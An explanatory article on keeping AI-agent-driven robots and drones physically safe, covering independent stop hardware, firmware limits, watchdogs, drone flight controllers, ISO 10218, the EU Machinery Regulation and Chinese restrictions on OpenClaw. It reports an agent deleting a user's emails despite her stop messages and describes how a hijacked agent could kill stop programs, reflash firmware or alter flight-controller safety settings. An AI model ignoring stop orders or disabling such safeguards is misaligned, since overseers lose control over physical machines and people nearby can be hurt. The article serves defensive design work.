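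A safety-rated controller is a separate computer that reads its own sensors, such as a bumper or a switch on a gate, and can cut the motors' power without the agent. Many run the same check on two channels and stop the machine if the results differ. If each channel independently missed one danger in 1,000, both would miss only one in a million. A shared power supply or programming error could remove much of this benefit. A hobby microcontroller can be just as independent of the agent, but it lacks the testing and certification that show how rarely a safety-rated device fails.

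Firmware limits apply to every command the motor board receives, whichever program sent it. On an arm, the board can estimate force from the motors' electric current. In the earlier example of an arm pressing down on a table, a limit of 20 newtons would take effect after 2 millimetres, or 0.02 seconds. But the limit must allow enough force to lift the arm and its load, so a strong arm can't always have a low limit.

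Firmware limits also depend on measurements. If the cable from a wheel sensor comes loose, the board may read a speed of zero and increase the power. A gearbox that turned the wheels five times more slowly would limit the robot to about 0.2 metres per second regardless of the sensor reading or the firmware, though the robot could then push about five times as hard.

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a fresh command arrives and makes the robot brake if it runs out. If commands normally come ten times a second, a half-second limit allows four in a row to go missing. In that half second, the robot rolls 10 centimetres at its indoor speed, or 50 centimetres at full speed, before it starts to brake. The watchdog detects only missing commands, so it does not protect against a hijacked agent that keeps sending speed commands. It can also miss a software crash if another program on the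 computer keeps repeating the last speed command.

Physical barriers work without correct measurements or timing. A stair gate keeps the wheeled robot from the stairs, and a metal stop on an arm's joint limits how far the joint can turn. Factories often put a switch on the gate of a robot's enclosure so that opening the gate stops the robot.

### Testing for independence

A safeguard is independent of the agent if a program with administrator rights on the agent's computer cannot disable it, delay it or change its limits. A software stop on that computer fails this test because the agent could end the stop program, edit it or keep the processor too busy to run it on time. A stop command in the runtime, such as ROSClaw's, has the same weakness, although it is still useful when the computer works properly.

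Summer Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop deleting her emails had to go through the agent. *OpenClaw Explained* (Rowe, 2026) relays a different account of how the deletions ended, in which someone cut the computer's power. Cutting the computer's power may not stop a robot, because the motors can have their own battery.

An agent can change a speed limit set in firmware if it can replace the board's firmware. Many hobby boards accept new firmware over the same USB cable that carries speed commands. Some boards also store the speed limit as an ordinary setting, so a single command can raise it. The owner can use a board that accepts only firmware signed by its maker, or one that accepts changes only when a physical switch is set to allow them. Either protection has to cover the stored settings as well as the firmware.

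The *ROS2 Integration Guidance* for ZeroClaw, another agent runtime, keeps fast control loops and watchdogs in ROS and says that safety-critical stops must "stay local to robot runtime regardless of agent health". A stop that follows this rule still works if the internet connection fails, the model is slow or the agent crashes.

The rule doesn't guarantee independence from a hijacked agent, which may be running normally. If ZeroClaw has administrator rights on the robot's own computer, it can end a stop program in ROS, even though that program is local to the robot. The stop has to be on separate hardware, or at least under an account that the agent can't control. A separate account gives no protection once an attacker has taken over the whole computer.

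### The wheeled robot

For the wheeled robot, a reasonable set of protections would be:

- an emergency stop on top of the robot, with a self-holding relay in the motors' power line;
- a motor board that limits each wheel to 4 radians per second, stops after half a second without commands and accepts new firmware or settings only when a switch is on;
- a second small board, with no data connection to the computer, that opens the relay when a bumper touches something or a downward-facing sensor detects a drop;
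- a gate at the top of the stairs.

These protections depend on one another. At the slowing rate used above, the robot needs 2 centimetres to brake from its indoor speed of 0.2 metres per second, but 50 centimetres from its full speed of 1 metre per second. A drop sensor just ahead of the front wheels could therefore stop the robot in time only at the indoor speed. If an attacker removed the speed limit, the gate would still be there.

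The owner can test the set with the robot on a block, its wheels off the ground and a card under the drop sensor:

1. End the driving program while the wheels are turning. They should begin to stop within about half a second.
2. Send the motor board a speed of 1 metre per second directly. The wheels should turn no faster than 4 radians per second.
3. Press the emergency stop while commands continue, then release it. The wheels should stay still until someone presses the start button.
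4. Remove the card. The wheels should stop even though the computer is still sending speeds.
5. Try to load new firmware and raise the speed limit with the switch off. The board should refuse both.

A robot that passes all five tests can still drive slowly through an open front door, block a hallway or follow a visitor. Cutting power to the motors leaves the camera and microphone on unless they share the same supply. Only a closed door or the checks on destination and authority can prevent a trip the robot shouldn't make, and those checks can't be relied on if the computer fails or is compromised.

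### A drone needs a way to land

An emergency stop that cuts power to a drone's motors in flight would make the drone fall. For the machines it covers, the Machinery Regulation does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would prevent the special measures needed to deal with the danger.

Many drones have a flight controller, a separate board that makes many corrections a second to keep the drone level. The agent can run on another computer and send the flight controller destinations. If the commands stop, the flight controller can make the drone hover briefly, then return or land. It can also land the drone when the battery runs low, or keep it inside a permitted area.

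Whether a drone can land safely depends on which of its systems still work. Descending from 10 metres at 1 metre per second takes 10 seconds. If the drone can no longer tell where it is and can only stay level, a wind of 3 metres per second could push it sideways by up to about 30 metres in that time. The owner therefore has to allow for a failure when choosing both the flying area and the landing program.

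The agent may also be able to change the flight controller's protections. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source flight-control programs, store many of these protections as settings, and a connected computer can normally change them over MAVLink. A hijacked agent with full access to that link could disable the automatic landing or switch off the motors in the air. A small device between the two computers could pass on only requests to land and destinations within the permitted area. This would block the agent's other commands, provided it had no second connection to the flight controller.

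If the agent misbehaves, a person can take over with a handheld radio control that connects directly to the drone's flight controller. This works only if someone is watching and the agent can't disable the radio override. If the flight controller fails, a parachute with its own trigger may help, but it needs enough height to open. Propeller guards and low weight reduce the harm a crash can do, and neither depends on software. After falling from the same height, a 250-gram drone has an eighth of the energy of a 2-kilogram one, ignoring air resistance.

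### What official guidance requires

On December 3, 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and factory machines. The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

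They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and to keep a way of returning to ordinary automation or manual control. Where possible, the equipment's network should send data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. This suits an agent that monitors a pump, but an agent that drives a robot needs a way to send commands. The advice is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so it doesn't apply to a robot at home. The robot's owner can still easily follow its main rule by letting the agent choose a destination but not whether the emergency stop works.

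Industrial robots have a more detailed standard, ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers emergency stops, protection against unexpected starts, speed monitoring, and mechanical and software limits on movement. The 2025 edition added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. It requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

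ISO wrote the standard for workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults. The description published by ANSI, the American standards institute, excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and airborne robots, so the standard covers neither the home robot nor the drone. ANSI notes elsewhere that people can use the standard's safety principles for other robots, but adding an emergency button to a hobby robot isn't enough to meet the standard.

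The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and comes closer to covering machines in the home. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the regulation will still apply from January 20, 2027, after the EU changed its AI rules in July 2026. The older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. The July change requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation by August 2, 2028.

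Several of the regulation's existing requirements are directly relevant to agents. Connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one, and neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings where that could be dangerous. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard either. A manufacturer would probably struggle to meet these requirements if any connected program could remove a robot arm's force limit.

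The regulation covers 3D printers but excludes many household appliances and leaves most aircraft safety to other EU law. A hobbyist's duties under it depend on whether they bought or built the machine. A private owner who substantially modifies a machine for their own use does not take on the manufacturer's duties, so adding OpenClaw to a bought robot at home would not normally create them. But the definition of a manufacturer includes a person who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use, so someone who builds a robot from parts could have more duties than someone who modifies a finished one. A company that sells the same robot has no exemption for private use.

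### Limiting where OpenClaw may run

Authorities can also keep agent software off important machines. In March 2026 China issued several warnings and restrictions on OpenClaw, though not a general ban. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office computers, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices banned it for certain employees, including on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw.

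Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" on March 11, telling users to install official updates, strictly limit internet exposure and grant only the rights a task needs.

The next day, China's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center went further in a warning to factories. It was concerned that companies were installing OpenClaw on the computers that operators and engineers use to control production. It warned that the agent could ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong commands, which could damage equipment or stop a production line. The center advised companies to give OpenClaw system-level privileges only as an exception, after a security assessment and approval, and to run it in an isolated zone with no direct connection to industrial control networks.

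On March 22, two Chinese cybersecurity bodies advised individuals to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in an isolated container, and to avoid administrator rights and everyday work computers, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). Rowe reports that Microsoft had similarly recommended full isolation and accounts without special privileges in February.

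The factory rule protects machines better than the advice for individuals. A hijacked agent that isn't connected to the control network can't reach the equipment directly, though it can still mislead a person who acts on its advice. A home user could follow the individual guidelines by running OpenClaw without administrator rights on a dedicated computer inside the wheeled robot, and still give it access to the motor port.
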